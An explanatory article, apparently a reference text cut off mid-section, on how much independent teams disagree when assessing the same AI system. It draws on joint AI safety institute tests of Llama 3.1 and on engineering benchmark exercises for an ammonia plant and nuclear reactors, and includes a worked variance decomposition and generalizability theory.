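# How much independent teams disagree when they assess the risks of the same AI system

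## What does it mean for two teams to disagree about the same AI system?

Governments, AI companies and outside testers assess AI systems to find out what the systems can do and how much harm they could cause. Two teams that assess the same system can reach different answers. In late 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the model scored 89.9% in the Singapore institute's test and 96.4% in the US institute's.

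All three institutes had the same model, so most of that gap must come from the testing. Nobody makes important decisions based on school maths scores, but companies and governments use the same general kind of test to judge whether a model could help someone break into a corporate network or make a biological weapon. A difference of a few points on those tests might change the advice, so it matters how much of the difference between two assessments comes from the assessors and how much from the system.

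Independent teams assess the same thing without seeing each other's work until they have finished. Analyst choices are everything a team decides for itself. The spread between teams is how far apart their results are for one system.

### The chain from system to verdict

A team that assesses an AI system makes its own choices at every step. It picks a hazard and a test, sets up the model, scores its outputs, summarizes the scores in a statistic, reasons about how the measured level of ability could lead to harm, and compares its conclusion with a threshold (the level of capability or risk that calls for a different decision).

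Teams can disagree before anyone has run a model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the published safety frameworks of three leading AI companies as they stood in July 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had a threshold for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic had dropped that category from its framework, though it still tested for the skill. A team that took its list of hazards from Anthropic's framework would have had no threshold for judging a cyber result.

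Each team then has to choose a test. In *Best Practice* (2026), the network of institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that outside evaluators first settle why they are testing, then define the ability they want to measure, and only then look for a test that measures it. Many public tests are now too easy to distinguish good models from very good ones. Others have leaked into training data, which inflates scores. Two teams that both want to measure, say, biology knowledge useful to an attacker could reasonably choose quite different sets of questions.

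The team then has to set the model up. For a test of an AI agent, this includes the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Set-up also includes elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. The team words the prompt, decides how long the model may reason and how random its outputs can be, and switches safeguards on or off. The choice of hosting company also matters, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. How much to tune the set-up depends on the purpose of the test. Identical prompts make it easier to compare models, while a prompt fitted to one model gives a better idea of what that model can do.

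Scoring is simple when each question has one right answer and a program can check it. For open-ended work, a team has to write or choose a marking scheme and use either human graders or a judge model, which is an AI model that scores another model's outputs.

The choice of statistical summary can change a result substantially. Suppose a model solves a task on one attempt in ten. A team that averages over attempts would correctly report a 10% success rate. A team that allows ten attempts and counts any success would also be correct to report about 65%, if the attempts are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

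Here the network's guidance stops, since its members left the interpretation of results out of its scope. Yet a score is still a long way from a risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and not its output. A risk model, in their sense, sets out the causal steps from a source of danger to actual harm and estimates how likely and how severe each path is. For misuse by an attacker, Anterola and colleagues write the expected yearly harm along one path as

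E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm from each success. They run the sum with and without AI and take the difference. A test score bears mainly on P, and even there somebody has to translate it. In the procedure that *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out, experts estimate what a given score implies for each factor, and a simulation then combines their answers into a distribution over the total. So the team chooses the paths, the experts and the baseline. If one team expects 1,000 attempts a year and another expects 10,000, their estimates of harm differ tenfold even though they accept the same test result.

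Teams that have agreed on everything so far can still disagree at the last step, which is comparing the result with a threshold. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, whereas Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much extra harm would result compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same capability can therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

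### Four reasons why results differ

Sampling error is the variation a team would see if it repeated its procedure with new questions or new model outputs. Setting the model's randomness setting to zero doesn't entirely remove this error, because outputs still vary with factors such as how the provider groups requests on its servers. Using more questions and more runs reduces it.

Some disagreements come from plain mistakes. When the three institutes compared code and transcripts for GSM8K, they traced their gap to their limits on the length of the model's output and to how their programs extracted the final answer from the text. A model that reaches the length limit before it states its answer gets a zero for a problem it may have solved. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Other mistakes are harder to spot. A team that tunes its prompts on the same questions it uses for its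 reported score will get an inflated result, and this can't be detected from the score alone.

Defensible choices are ones that competent people can make differently without anyone being wrong. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the US institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British institute gave the model basic instructions, and its score was almost 10 points lower. Debugging would not close that gap. Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues had 164 research teams test the same hypotheses on the same financial data. They call this sort of variation "erratic as opposed to erroneous", because no single path through the analysis is the right one.

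The remaining possibility is that the teams answered different questions, which can happen even when they have the same score. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The error bars are larger for the wider population, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant on the test questions but not on the wider population. Two teams with identical transcripts could therefore disagree about whether model A beats model B.

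These last two reasons are hard to separate, and people disagree about where one ends and the other begins. One could say that the US institute measured what Llama can do for someone who puts in effort, while the British institute measured what it does for a casual user. Auspurg and Bruderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, make a similar argument about a well-known study in which many teams analysed the same data on football referees. They argue that the teams diverged mainly because the research question was unclear. When Auspurg and Bruderl reanalysed the data with a precise question, the results fell within a narrow range.

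Asking a more precise question seems to remove only part of the disagreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the same data, hypothesis and definition of the quantity to estimate, and the agents still reached sharply different conclusions. The agents controlled for different variables, ran different regressions and pooled data over time in different ways. The researchers also varied the underlying models and assigned personas, which gave the agents more reason to diverge than a uniform group would have had.

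### Random, knowledge and operational uncertainty

Engineers faced this problem long before AI testers did. In the ASSURANCE project, seven teams each analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) starts from two kinds of uncertainty that risk analysts generally recognise.

Random (aleatory) uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether a valve fails this year or what the weather is like when it does. Analysts can describe it with a probability distribution but cannot eliminate it through research. Knowledge (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what people don't yet understand, and research can reduce it. For example, when the project ran, specialists had no settled account of what happens when a ship's tank ruptures and cold liquid ammonia pours onto water.

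Neither kind covered everything that separated the teams. Experience had shown, for instance, that different analysts could run the same computer code and get significantly different results. So Lauridsen and colleagues added "operational" uncertainty, which comes from the judgement and constraints of the people doing the analysis. Under it they list:

- the choice between databases of failure rates, and between figures within one database;
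- the choice of method for finding hazards and for estimating how often they occur;
- the choice of physical models and the way analysts use them;
- the pull of a regulatory setting that prescribes certain values or models;
- how complete the analysis is, given limits of time and money and where the team draws its boundaries;
- the analysts' own background and experience.

They also considered an older division into uncertainty about input values, about the form of the model, and about what the model leaves out. They thought it described the spread between teams better than the division into random and knowledge uncertainty did, but kept their own term because operational choices are involved in all three.

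The scheme applies fairly directly to AI. A model that solves a task on Monday and fails it on Tuesday shows random uncertainty. Not knowing how well success in a simulated network predicts success against a real company is knowledge uncertainty. Operational uncertainty comes from choices such as how long a team spends on prompts or what budget it gives the model. Touzet and colleagues judge that uncertainty about advanced AI is largely knowledge uncertainty, which is plausible for the final risk estimate. But gaps in knowledge also leave teams with choices to make. When there is no accepted way to convert a test score into an estimate of attack success, each team has to improvise one. Common rules could make these conversions more similar even if nobody learned more about the risk.

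### Why one team's error bar cannot show the spread

Testers usually publish a score with an error bar, and readers tend to take the bar as the uncertainty of the result. A simple model shows what it leaves out. Write team i's result as

yᵢ = m + tᵢ + eᵢ

where m is the average result over all competent teams, tᵢ is the shift due to team i's own choices, and eᵢ is sampling error. If the team repeats its procedure, eᵢ changes each time and tᵢ stays the same. The team can estimate the size of eᵢ from its own data, but a constant shift leaves no trace there. (Nor is m necessarily the truth, since all the teams could share an error.)

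A bigger test reduces sampling error but doesn't change tᵢ. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 0.95 percentage points. With 100,000 questions, it falls to about 0.095. On SQuAD 2.0, the American and British institutes published scores 9.4 points apart, with error bars of ±0.3 and ±0.4 points.

Independent teams' results often vary more than their stated uncertainties imply. In one of the tests that Menkveld and colleagues set, a typical team's standard error implied that the middle half of estimates would span about 3.4 percentage points, but they spanned 6.7. Chemists call the variation that stated uncertainties don't account for "dark uncertainty". Thompson and Ellison's *Dark uncertainty* (2012) describes an exercise in which laboratories measured the lead in samples of tuna. The laboratories' reported uncertainties implied a standard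 deviation of 0.031 parts per million across their results, but the observed figure was 0.122, about four times as large. Laboratories that had based their stated uncertainty on repeating their own procedure were by far the most likely to have errors much larger than they had allowed for.

A team could vary its own prompts and settings and report the range of results. The institutes did some of this in their pilot, and it helps, but it covers only the alternatives the team thinks of. Thompson and Ellison make the same complaint about chemists' uncertainty budgets, which can't include an effect that the scientist isn't yet aware of. Current statistical practice in AI testing mostly doesn't measure differences between teams. The method that NIST proposes, for example, splits the variance in results into a part between questions and a part within repeated answers to the same question, with no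 term for the team that ran the test.

### Two meanings of "benchmark", and three bodies of evidence

To measure that missing term, several teams have to assess the same thing. Engineers call this a benchmark exercise, which examines the teams by comparing their analyses of the same plant or system. In AI, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as GSM8K, on which testers score models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes such tests as a common measurement instrument. The institutes' joint pilot comes close to a benchmark exercise in the engineering sense, with Llama as the system the teams analysed.

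Three bodies of evidence bear on the size of the spread, and each holds something different fixed.

In engineering benchmark exercises, several teams assess the same plant. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, reviews four that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised, on subjects ranging from system reliability to human error. In the ASSURANCE exercise, every team got the same plant documents and the same answers to its questions, then used its own approach to identify hazards and map the risk. These exercises cover every step of a risk assessment, which makes them the closest match to a full AI assessment, but each involved only a handful of teams.

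In many-analysts studies, many research teams answer the same question from one dataset, so their answers can't differ because of sampling luck. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, examined one claim from each of 100 published studies. At least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each claim, and 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a tolerance. But such studies start after the data have been collected, and an AI tester's choices also shape the data.

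In joint tests of AI models, each team tests the same model, or nearly the same one, since hosting and version can differ between teams. This evidence is the most direct, but there is also the least of it. Each team generates its own outputs, so differences in results can reflect sampling error as well as the teams' choices. In the 2024 pilot, experts from the three institutes also met weekly during the work, so even those teams were not fully independent.

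## How is the analysts' share of the spread calculated?

The three institutes that tested Llama showed that testers can differ, but they couldn't show whether testers differ more than models do because they all tested the same model. That comparison requires several teams to assess the same set of items. In the ASSURANCE exercise, six teams each estimated how often the same accidents would happen at an ammonia store. A reader can calculate the analysts' share from a small table of their estimates, using little more than averages and squares.

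### Seven teams and one ammonia store

In ASSURANCE's predecessor, which ran from 1988 to 1990, 11 European teams analysed the risks of one chemical plant and got very different results. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the exercise did not let anyone trace the differences to their sources in enough detail. So the coordinators of ASSURANCE, which ran from May 1998 to April 2001, split the work into stages and compared the teams' results after each one.

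The plant stored ammonia for a fertiliser factory. One refrigerated tank held up to 15,000 tonnes at −33 °C, and ten pressurised tanks held up to 100 tonnes each. Ships, trucks and a pipeline brought the ammonia in. The seven teams came from six countries and included a national regulator, a university and several research institutes. They visited the site once, for two days, and then sent their questions through the coordinators.

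In the first stage, each team looked for hazards. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues report in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses* that no two teams used exactly the same method, yet all of them found the most severe accidents. The teams differed more in their vocabulary than in the hazards they listed. In *ASSURANCE*, the French team's account, Hourtolou (2002) notes that a frequency one team classed as probable was "very improbable" on another team's scale. The teams then agreed on 11 reference accidents that everyone would analyse.

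Six teams estimated a yearly frequency for these accidents. Two took figures for whole accidents from general databases of equipment failures. The other four built fault trees, which work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, or event trees, which work forward from a first failure, or both. The French team gave no frequencies. It counted how many independent failures each accident would require, and treated an accident that needed four as less likely than one that needed two.

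The table shows the eight accidents for which all six numerical teams gave a figure. The entries are base-10 logarithms of the yearly frequency, so −4 means once in 10,000 years, and a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. The team and accident numbers come from Lauridsen and colleagues. Team 6 was the French team.

| Accident | Team 1 | Team 2 | Team 3 | Team 4 | Team 5 | Team 7 | Mean | Highest ÷ lowest frequency |
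|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Leak from 8-inch feed pipe | −4.02 | −5.11 | −3.68 | −5.30 | −4.80 | −4.70 | −4.60 | 42 |
| 2. Break in 4-inch pipe | −3.70 | −3.35 | −3.41 | −4.00 | −4.23 | −3.14 | −3.64 | 12 |
| 4. Failure of ship unloading arm | −3.32 | −3.32 | −2.24 | −2.30 | −5.39 | −5.00 | −3.59 | 1,400 |
| 10. Break in 20-inch pipe | −5.12 | −6.00 | −4.05 | −6.00 | −6.06 | −6.01 | −5.54 | 100 |
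| 14. Rupture of a pressurised tank | −5.80 | −6.30 | −5.60 | −6.30 | −4.89 | −5.70 | −5.76 | 26 |
| 15. Break in 4-inch distribution pipe | −4.22 | −7.47 | −3.64 | −4.70 | −4.96 | −6.31 | −5.22 | 6,800 |
| 17. Failure of truck unloading arm | −5.33 | −6.82 | −2.43 | −4.22 | −4.17 | −6.00 | −4.83 | 25,000 |
| 18. Rupture of a truck's tank | −7.96 | −8.82 | −6.64 | −6.92 | −8.13 | −7.57 | −7.67 | 150 |
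| **Mean** | −4.93 | −5.90 | −3.96 | −4.97 | −5.33 | −5.55 | −5.11 | |

Team 3 expected the truck unloading arm to break or come loose about once in 270 years, while Team 2 expected this about once in 7 million years. The teams agreed most closely on the 4-inch pipe, where the highest estimate was still 12 times the lowest. The table omits three accidents because each lacked a figure from one team. For these, the highest estimate was between 100 and 20,000 times the lowest.

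The numerical teams agreed much better about the order. All six ranked the truck's tank as the least likely of these eight accidents, and four ranked the ship arm as the most likely. Teams 3 and 4 ranked all eight identically except for swapping second and third place, although team 3's frequencies were on average ten times higher. The French team's count of failures gave almost the opposite order, with the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship arm among the least likely. Lauridsen and colleagues attributed this to the method, because the number of barriers is a poor guide to risk unless somebody also judges how good each barrier is.

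The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a release. If a pressurised tank ruptured in unfavourable weather, team 5 estimated that the ammonia cloud would stay lethal to 1% of people out to 570 metres, while team 3 estimated 3,800 metres. Some national rules for building near chemical plants depend on the yearly chance that an accident would kill someone who stayed at a given spot. The teams' estimates of the average distance at which that chance fell to 1 in 100,000 ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres. For 1 in a million, the range was narrower, from 820 to 1,676 metres. At either threshold, planning zones would have differed considerably depending on which team's estimate was used.

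### Where the differences came from

A team typically estimates how often a pipe breaks by multiplying a failure rate per metre by the pipe's length and by the fraction of the year it is in use. For the 8-inch feed pipe, teams 1 and 4 used almost the same failure rate, about one break per 10 million metres per year. But team 1 counted 966 metres of pipe and team 4 counted 50, so their answers differed by a factor of 19. Team 3 counted only 10 metres but got the highest frequency because it included damage from outside impacts, which made up most of its estimate.

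The wording of the accidents made this likely. The coordinators had taken the accidents from the French team's list, which specified where a pipe would break. That is enough for a method that doesn't use frequencies, but a team that needs a frequency also has to know how much pipe to count.

Time in use mattered even more for the 4-inch distribution pipe. Five teams assumed it was in use all year, while team 2 assumed it was in use for five hours a year. That assumption alone lowers team 2's frequency estimate by a factor of about 1,750.

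Teams using the same database could also disagree. For the refrigerated tank, teams 1 and 2 used the same source, but their figures differed by a factor of 50. One team had classified it as a tank with a protective outer shell and the other as a full-containment tank.

Team 3's figure for the truck arm has another explanation. The team split the accident into four possible causes: a mechanical break, a truck that moves by accident, a defective flange, and a badly made connection. Databases had a figure only for the mechanical break, so the team had to guess the other three, and the guesses far outweighed the database figure.

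Lauridsen and colleagues thought some of these causes were faults of the exercise, because in an ordinary risk analysis the analyst can ask the plant's staff how long the pipe is. So the teams recalculated with common inputs, such as 10 metres for every pipe and eight ship deliveries a year. For most accidents, the highest and lowest estimates were then within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other, but for the truck arm they still differed by a factor of 14,000.

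### Splitting the variance

Lauridsen and colleagues reported ranges, which depend only on the two most extreme teams and tend to grow as more teams join. This section uses variance instead, because variance takes in every team's figure and can be divided into parts. The division below is this reference's own calculation from their published frequencies.

It starts from logarithms because the teams' choices mostly multiply. If one team counts twice as much pipe as another, it doubles its frequency whether the accident is common or rare, and on a log scale that is the same step everywhere. Each entry in the table is then a sum of four parts:

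yᵢⱼ = m + sⱼ + tᵢ + rᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is the log frequency that team i gave to accident j, and m is the mean of all 48 entries, −5.11. The term sⱼ is accident j's average over teams minus m, and tᵢ is team i's average over accidents minus m. The remainder, rᵢⱼ, is what is left of yᵢⱼ after subtracting m, sⱼ and tᵢ.

The truck arm's mean is −4.83, so s is +0.28. Team 3's mean is −3.96, so t is +1.15. Adding s and t to m gives a prediction of −3.68 for team 3's estimate of the truck arm, or about once in 4,800 years. The team's actual entry was −2.43, which leaves a remainder of +1.25. Because of the three guesses, the estimate was about 18 times as high as the team's general pessimism would explain.

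The next step is to add up how much variation each part accounts for.

- **Accidents.** Subtract the overall mean from each accident's mean, square the result, add up the eight squares and multiply by six, since six teams lie behind each mean. The answer is 72.0. The truck's tank alone contributes 39.5 of this.
- **Teams.** Do the same with the six team means and multiply by eight, since each covers eight accidents. The answer is 17.9, of which team 3 contributes 10.5.
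- **Remainder.** Square all 48 remainders and add them up. The answer is 24.0.

Dividing each total by its degrees of freedom gives the "mean square". The degrees of freedom are the number of values that could still vary once the means are fixed. There are 7 for the eight accidents, 5 for the six teams, and 7 × 5 = 35 for the remainder.

The mean squares for accidents and teams are not yet variance components, because they also include remainder variance. Even if all six teams had the same general tendency, their means would differ a little by chance. *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models* (Mondal, Candel and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same model for medical raters, shows how much remainder variance is included. The mean square for accidents estimates the remainder variance plus six times the accident variance, and the mean square for teams estimates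 the remainder variance plus eight times the team variance. Each variance component is therefore estimated by subtracting the remainder's mean square and dividing the result by six for accidents or eight for teams.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 72.0 | 7 | 10.29 | (10.29 − 0.69) ÷ 6 = 1.60 | 60% |
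| Teams | 17.9 | 5 | 3.59 | (3.59 − 0.69) ÷ 8 = 0.36 | 14% |
| Remainder | 24.0 | 35 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 26% |

The analysts' share is the team component plus the remainder, divided by the total: (0.36 + 0.69) ÷ 2.65, or about 40%. The other 60% reflects differences between accidents that the teams, on average, agreed about.

The analysts' variance of 1.05 gives a standard deviation of 1.02 on the log scale, or a factor of about 10.6. If the logs follow a bell curve, roughly two-thirds of teams' estimates would be within a factor of 10.6 of the average team's. The gap between two teams varies more than the gap between one team and the average, because both teams can differ from the average. In about half of all pairs, the two teams' estimates would differ by more than a factor of nine.

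For someone who only wants to know which accident to worry about first, 40% is too high, because team 3 can be pessimistic about everything without changing its ranking. Mondal and colleagues therefore distinguish "agreement", which counts a team's general shift as error, from "consistency", which leaves it out. Without the team component, the analysts account for 0.69 of 2.29, or 30%. Someone who compares a frequency with a legal limit needs the agreement version.

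One of the 48 entries is probably a misprint. Team 5's frequency for the ship arm appears as 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, but the inputs listed for that team, six deliveries a year at 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ each, give 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. Lauridsen and colleagues and Hourtolou both record that team 5 got 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ when the teams recalculated with eight deliveries, which is consistent with 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ for six. Correcting the entry lowers the analysts' share from 40% to 37%.

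The small sample of six teams and eight accidents matters much more than the misprint. A rough 95% interval for the analysts' share runs from about 10% to 70%. Removing Team 3 alone lowers the team component from 0.36 to 0.08 and the share to 33%. So although "about 40%" fairly describes these teams and accidents, it is a weak guide to what another seven institutes would have produced.

### Why a share needs a population of systems

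The truck's tank accounted for more than half of the variation between accidents. If the coordinators had left it off the list, the analysts' variance would have risen only from 1.05 to 1.10, but the variance between accidents would have fallen from 1.60 to 0.62. The analysts' share would therefore have risen from 40% to 64%. The same teams would have looked much less reliable because the remaining accidents are more alike.

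This is a general property of such ratios. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, which deals with medical raters, warns that the same measurement error looks more important in a uniform group of patients than in a varied one. Similarly, a thermometer that is off by half a degree can distinguish summer from winter but is too inaccurate to compare the body temperatures of two healthy people.

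The recalculation with common inputs shows the same effect. In the printed figures, the analysts' variance fell by about a quarter, from 1.05 to 0.77, but their share stayed at about 40% because the variance between accidents fell as well. Setting every pipe to 10 metres brought the teams' results closer together and also removed real differences between the pipes.

Another figure looks wrong. Team 5's frequency for the truck's tank rose more than 600-fold in the recalculation, to 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, although the new inputs should have raised it only by about half, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Correcting both this entry and the earlier misprint reduces the analysts' variance by a third and their share from 37% to 32%. Even the corrected share understates how much closer the teams had moved.

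When teams assess only one system, there is no variance between systems, so the analysts' share is always 100%. The American and Singaporean institutes scored Llama 6.5 points apart on GSM8K before they fixed their code and 0.2 points apart afterwards, but the share was 100% both times. A single-model comparison is useful for measuring the spread in points, but it can't show how large the analysts' share is.

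For AI, then, the analysts' share of the spread depends on which models go into the calculation. If several teams test ten models that range from small and old to large and new, the models will differ enormously, and differences between the teams will account for very little of the spread. If the same teams test three leading models that are a few points apart, differences between the teams could easily decide which model comes first. A regulator who has to choose between those three, or say whether one of them is over a threshold, should care about the share calculated from those three. The standard deviation between teams carries over better from one set of models to another, though not perfectly, since teams may disagree more about some kinds of model than others.

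The variance between accidents also includes any mistake that all the teams shared. Researchers can check for such mistakes in models of how an ammonia cloud spreads by comparing the models with measurements from real releases, as 21 groups did in a 2021 to 2024 exercise described in ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*. Nobody can run a similar check on an accident that the teams expect to happen once in 100,000 years.

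### What the remainder contains

The remainder is the largest part of the analysts' share. It combines sampling error with interaction, which is a team's particular way of treating a particular accident. The two can't be separated when there is only one figure per team per accident, so Mondal and colleagues leave the interaction out of their model.

In ASSURANCE, almost all of the remainder must be interaction, because a team that looks up the same failure rate and multiplies it by the same length will get the same answer every time. Some of the largest remainders have known causes, such as team 3's guesses about the truck arm and team 2's estimate of five hours a year for the distribution pipe, which is about 29 times lower than team 2's general optimism would predict. It is fair to attribute these remainders to the analysts.

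An AI test is different. If each team tested each model once, the remainder would contain sampling error as well as interaction, and the analysts would get the blame for both. The remedy is for each team to run its whole procedure on each model at least twice, with new outputs and ideally new questions. The variation between a team's own repeats then measures sampling error, and one can subtract it. With four components the analysts' share becomes

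(σ²ₜ + σ²ₛₜ) ÷ (σ²ₛ + σ²ₜ + σ²ₛₜ + σ²ₑ)

where σ² is a variance and the subscripts stand for systems (s), teams (t), the interaction between the two (st) and sampling error (e).

More repeats would not separate the effect of a team from the effect of its method. The two teams that relied on general databases gave frequencies about three times lower, on average, than the four that built trees. This is very weak evidence that the method matters, because both groups are small and the four tree-builders' own frequencies differed by a factor of 87, from team 3 at the top to team 2 at the bottom. Separating the two effects requires several teams for each method, as in some studies of human error at nuclear plants.

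The ASSURANCE teams tried to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the person using it. They wanted to give every model the same inputs, so that any remaining difference would come from the models. Hourtolou explains that this failed because the models required different inputs. Some needed only the diameter and length of a pipe, while others also required the cause of the leak or the number of valves and joints. The choice of model therefore determined which judgements the analyst had to make.

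AI testers may run into the same problem. Two teams with different scaffolds can't simply swap prompts, because a prompt written for one scaffold may refer to tools that the other doesn't have.

### Generalizability theory

The calculation above is a simple case of generalizability theory, a framework that the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963 for judging how dependable a measurement is. A score is dependable to the extent that it would hold up under other conditions that the user would have accepted just as readily. Each kind of condition is called a "facet". The team was the only facet in ASSURANCE, but an AI test could have many, such as the wording of the prompt, the scaffold, the judge model and the team.

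A generalizability study (G-study) estimates the variance components, as in the table above, and a decision study (D-study) uses them to predict how dependable a different design would be. For example, if a planner averaged the log frequencies of three ASSURANCE teams, the analysts' variance would fall to a third of 1.05, and the standard deviation would fall from a factor of 10.6 to a factor of about 3.9. Reducing it to a factor of two would take 12 teams.

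Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, works through an example with AI models as the raters. The data are simulated, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence about any real model. Three language models each mark 120 short texts by language learners, five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions. Most researchers would check only whether one model's marks agree when it marks the same texts repeatedly with the same wording. In this example they agree almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.93 out of 1.

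When the choice of model and wording is counted as a source of error, the reliability of a single mark drops to 0.74 for ranking the texts and 0.67 for their actual marks. The largest source of error is disagreement between the models about which texts are better, which no number of repeats with one model would reveal.

In Kishore's decision study, five runs with one model and one wording raise the ranking reliability from 0.74 to only 0.78. Four marks, one from each combination of two models and two wordings, raise it to 0.88. By the same logic, a second team with a rougher test could well improve an AI assessment more than five times as many runs by the first team.

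The user also has to decide whether a facet is random or fixed. A facet is random if it is a sample from a larger group that the user wants to draw conclusions about, and fixed if it covers everything the user cares about. When Kishore treats the three models as fixed, the reliability of the full set-up rises from 0.93 to 0.98, but the result then applies only to those three models. The 40% for ASSURANCE treats the teams as random, which is the right choice for someone who wants to know what another competent team would have concluded. This assumption is generous, because the seven teams were experienced institutes that had volunteered for a research project, not a random sample of all the firms that write risk analyses.

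The method's main weakness is that its estimates are imprecise when there are few raters. In Kishore's example, the variance due to some models being stricter than others is estimated at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Three models are too few to estimate this variance precisely, however many texts they mark. Three institutes would also be too few, even if they tested a hundred AI models.

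*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applies the theory to real AI safety tests. Gringras ran six leading models through four benchmarks for properties such as bias and sycophancy, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, and scored about 60,000 answers. Gringras tested whether an overall safety score, averaged over these conditions, reliably separates the models. The generalizability coefficient, which would be 1 if the score reflected only stable differences between models, was 0.25. Its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, so the overall score might be nearly worthless or quite good. Gringras concludes that a single combined score should not decide whether a company releases a model.

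Even that wide interval does not include variation between teams of analysts, because one researcher designed the study and every model went through the same software.

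## How far apart were teams that analysed the same reactor?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre organised the same kind of exercise for nuclear reactors before it turned to chemical plants. Much like AI assessors, reactor analysts have to estimate how likely a whole chain of safeguards is to fail, even though the resulting accident has almost never happened.

### How a reactor risk analysis works

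An analyst starts with something going wrong, such as the loss of the pumps that normally feed water to the steam generators. An event tree then branches at each safeguard, such as reactor shutdown or emergency feedwater, and a fault tree for each safeguard shows the broken valves, dead circuits and human mistakes that could make it fail. The analyst gives each of these basic failures a probability, taken from operating records, tables or judgement. The analyst then multiplies the probabilities along each path to a damaged core and adds up the paths to get the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per year.

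Multiplying failure probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps and each fails to start one time in 100. If they fail independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But if 5% of each pump's failures come from something that also disables the other pump, such as a maintenance mistake repeated on both, then both fail about 6 times in 10,000. If the share is 20%, both fail about 21 times in 10,000. These common-cause failures, as engineers call them, are rare, so there is little data on them and two analysts can easily choose different percentages.

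### The Joint Research Centre's four exercises

The Centre wanted to find out how uncertain such analyses were and eventually to agree on standard procedures. It began with systems reliability, the chance that a safety system fails when needed. The main lesson of this early work, according to Amendola (1986), was that each team's own error range was much narrower than the spread of the teams' point estimates. The American and British scores for Llama on SQuAD 2.0 showed the same pattern.

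The second exercise covered common-cause failures, which can strike several components at once. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) describes how ten teams identified, modelled and quantified these failures in the same set of problems, based on the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany, and then compared and discussed their results. One contractor's report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warns of two kinds of error that make an assessment extremely pessimistic. Both arise when analysts apply data from one system to another with a different number of backups. The report also concludes that the right method depends on the purpose of the analysis and the data available, which leaves much to the analyst's judgement.

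The third exercise covered human error and the fourth covered whole sequences of events. By the fourth, the organisers were seeking agreement more than new methods. Project records on CORDIS, the Commission's research database, describe a plan to use fault trees to analyse a complete accident sequence at a European pressurised water reactor, because only this would correctly capture how the plant's systems depend on each other. According to the same records, another participant, SRD, planned to reuse techniques from the common-cause and human-error exercises and report whether they were adequate.

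### Fifteen teams and the same human mistakes

The human-error exercise shows most clearly what happened as the organisers took choices away from the teams. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part, drawn from industry, electricity companies, licensing organisations and research institutes (Poucet, 1988, *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*). Each had to estimate human error probabilities, the chances that a plant's operators fail at a defined action. The fullest account is *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008), a review for the US nuclear regulator.

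One of the two tasks concerned routine testing and maintenance of the systems that feed water to the steam generators at a German reactor. Every team got the written procedures, descriptions of the control panels, details of the staff and their training, and a video of people doing the work. Each team also got the answers to the other teams' questions. The teams then went through three rounds.

In the first round, each team used its own methods and data. The organisers could hardly compare the results or say how far apart they were, because the teams had divided the work into different steps or concentrated on different parts of it.

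For the second round, the organisers removed differences in the underlying assumptions and had every team analyse the same two mistakes, which were failing to notice a failed check valve and leaving vent valves open after a test. They also told the teams to use two methods. With THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), an analyst breaks a task into small actions and looks up a probability for each in tables. With SLIM (Success Likelihood Index Methodology), experts rate the conditions that affect performance, such as stress or training, and the analyst converts the ratings into a probability. The estimates still varied widely. Teams had interpreted the mistakes differently, broken them down to different levels of detail, and disagreed about whether certain actions were necessary. They also differed on how likely operators were to catch a mistake in time and how much one error raises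 the chance of the next.

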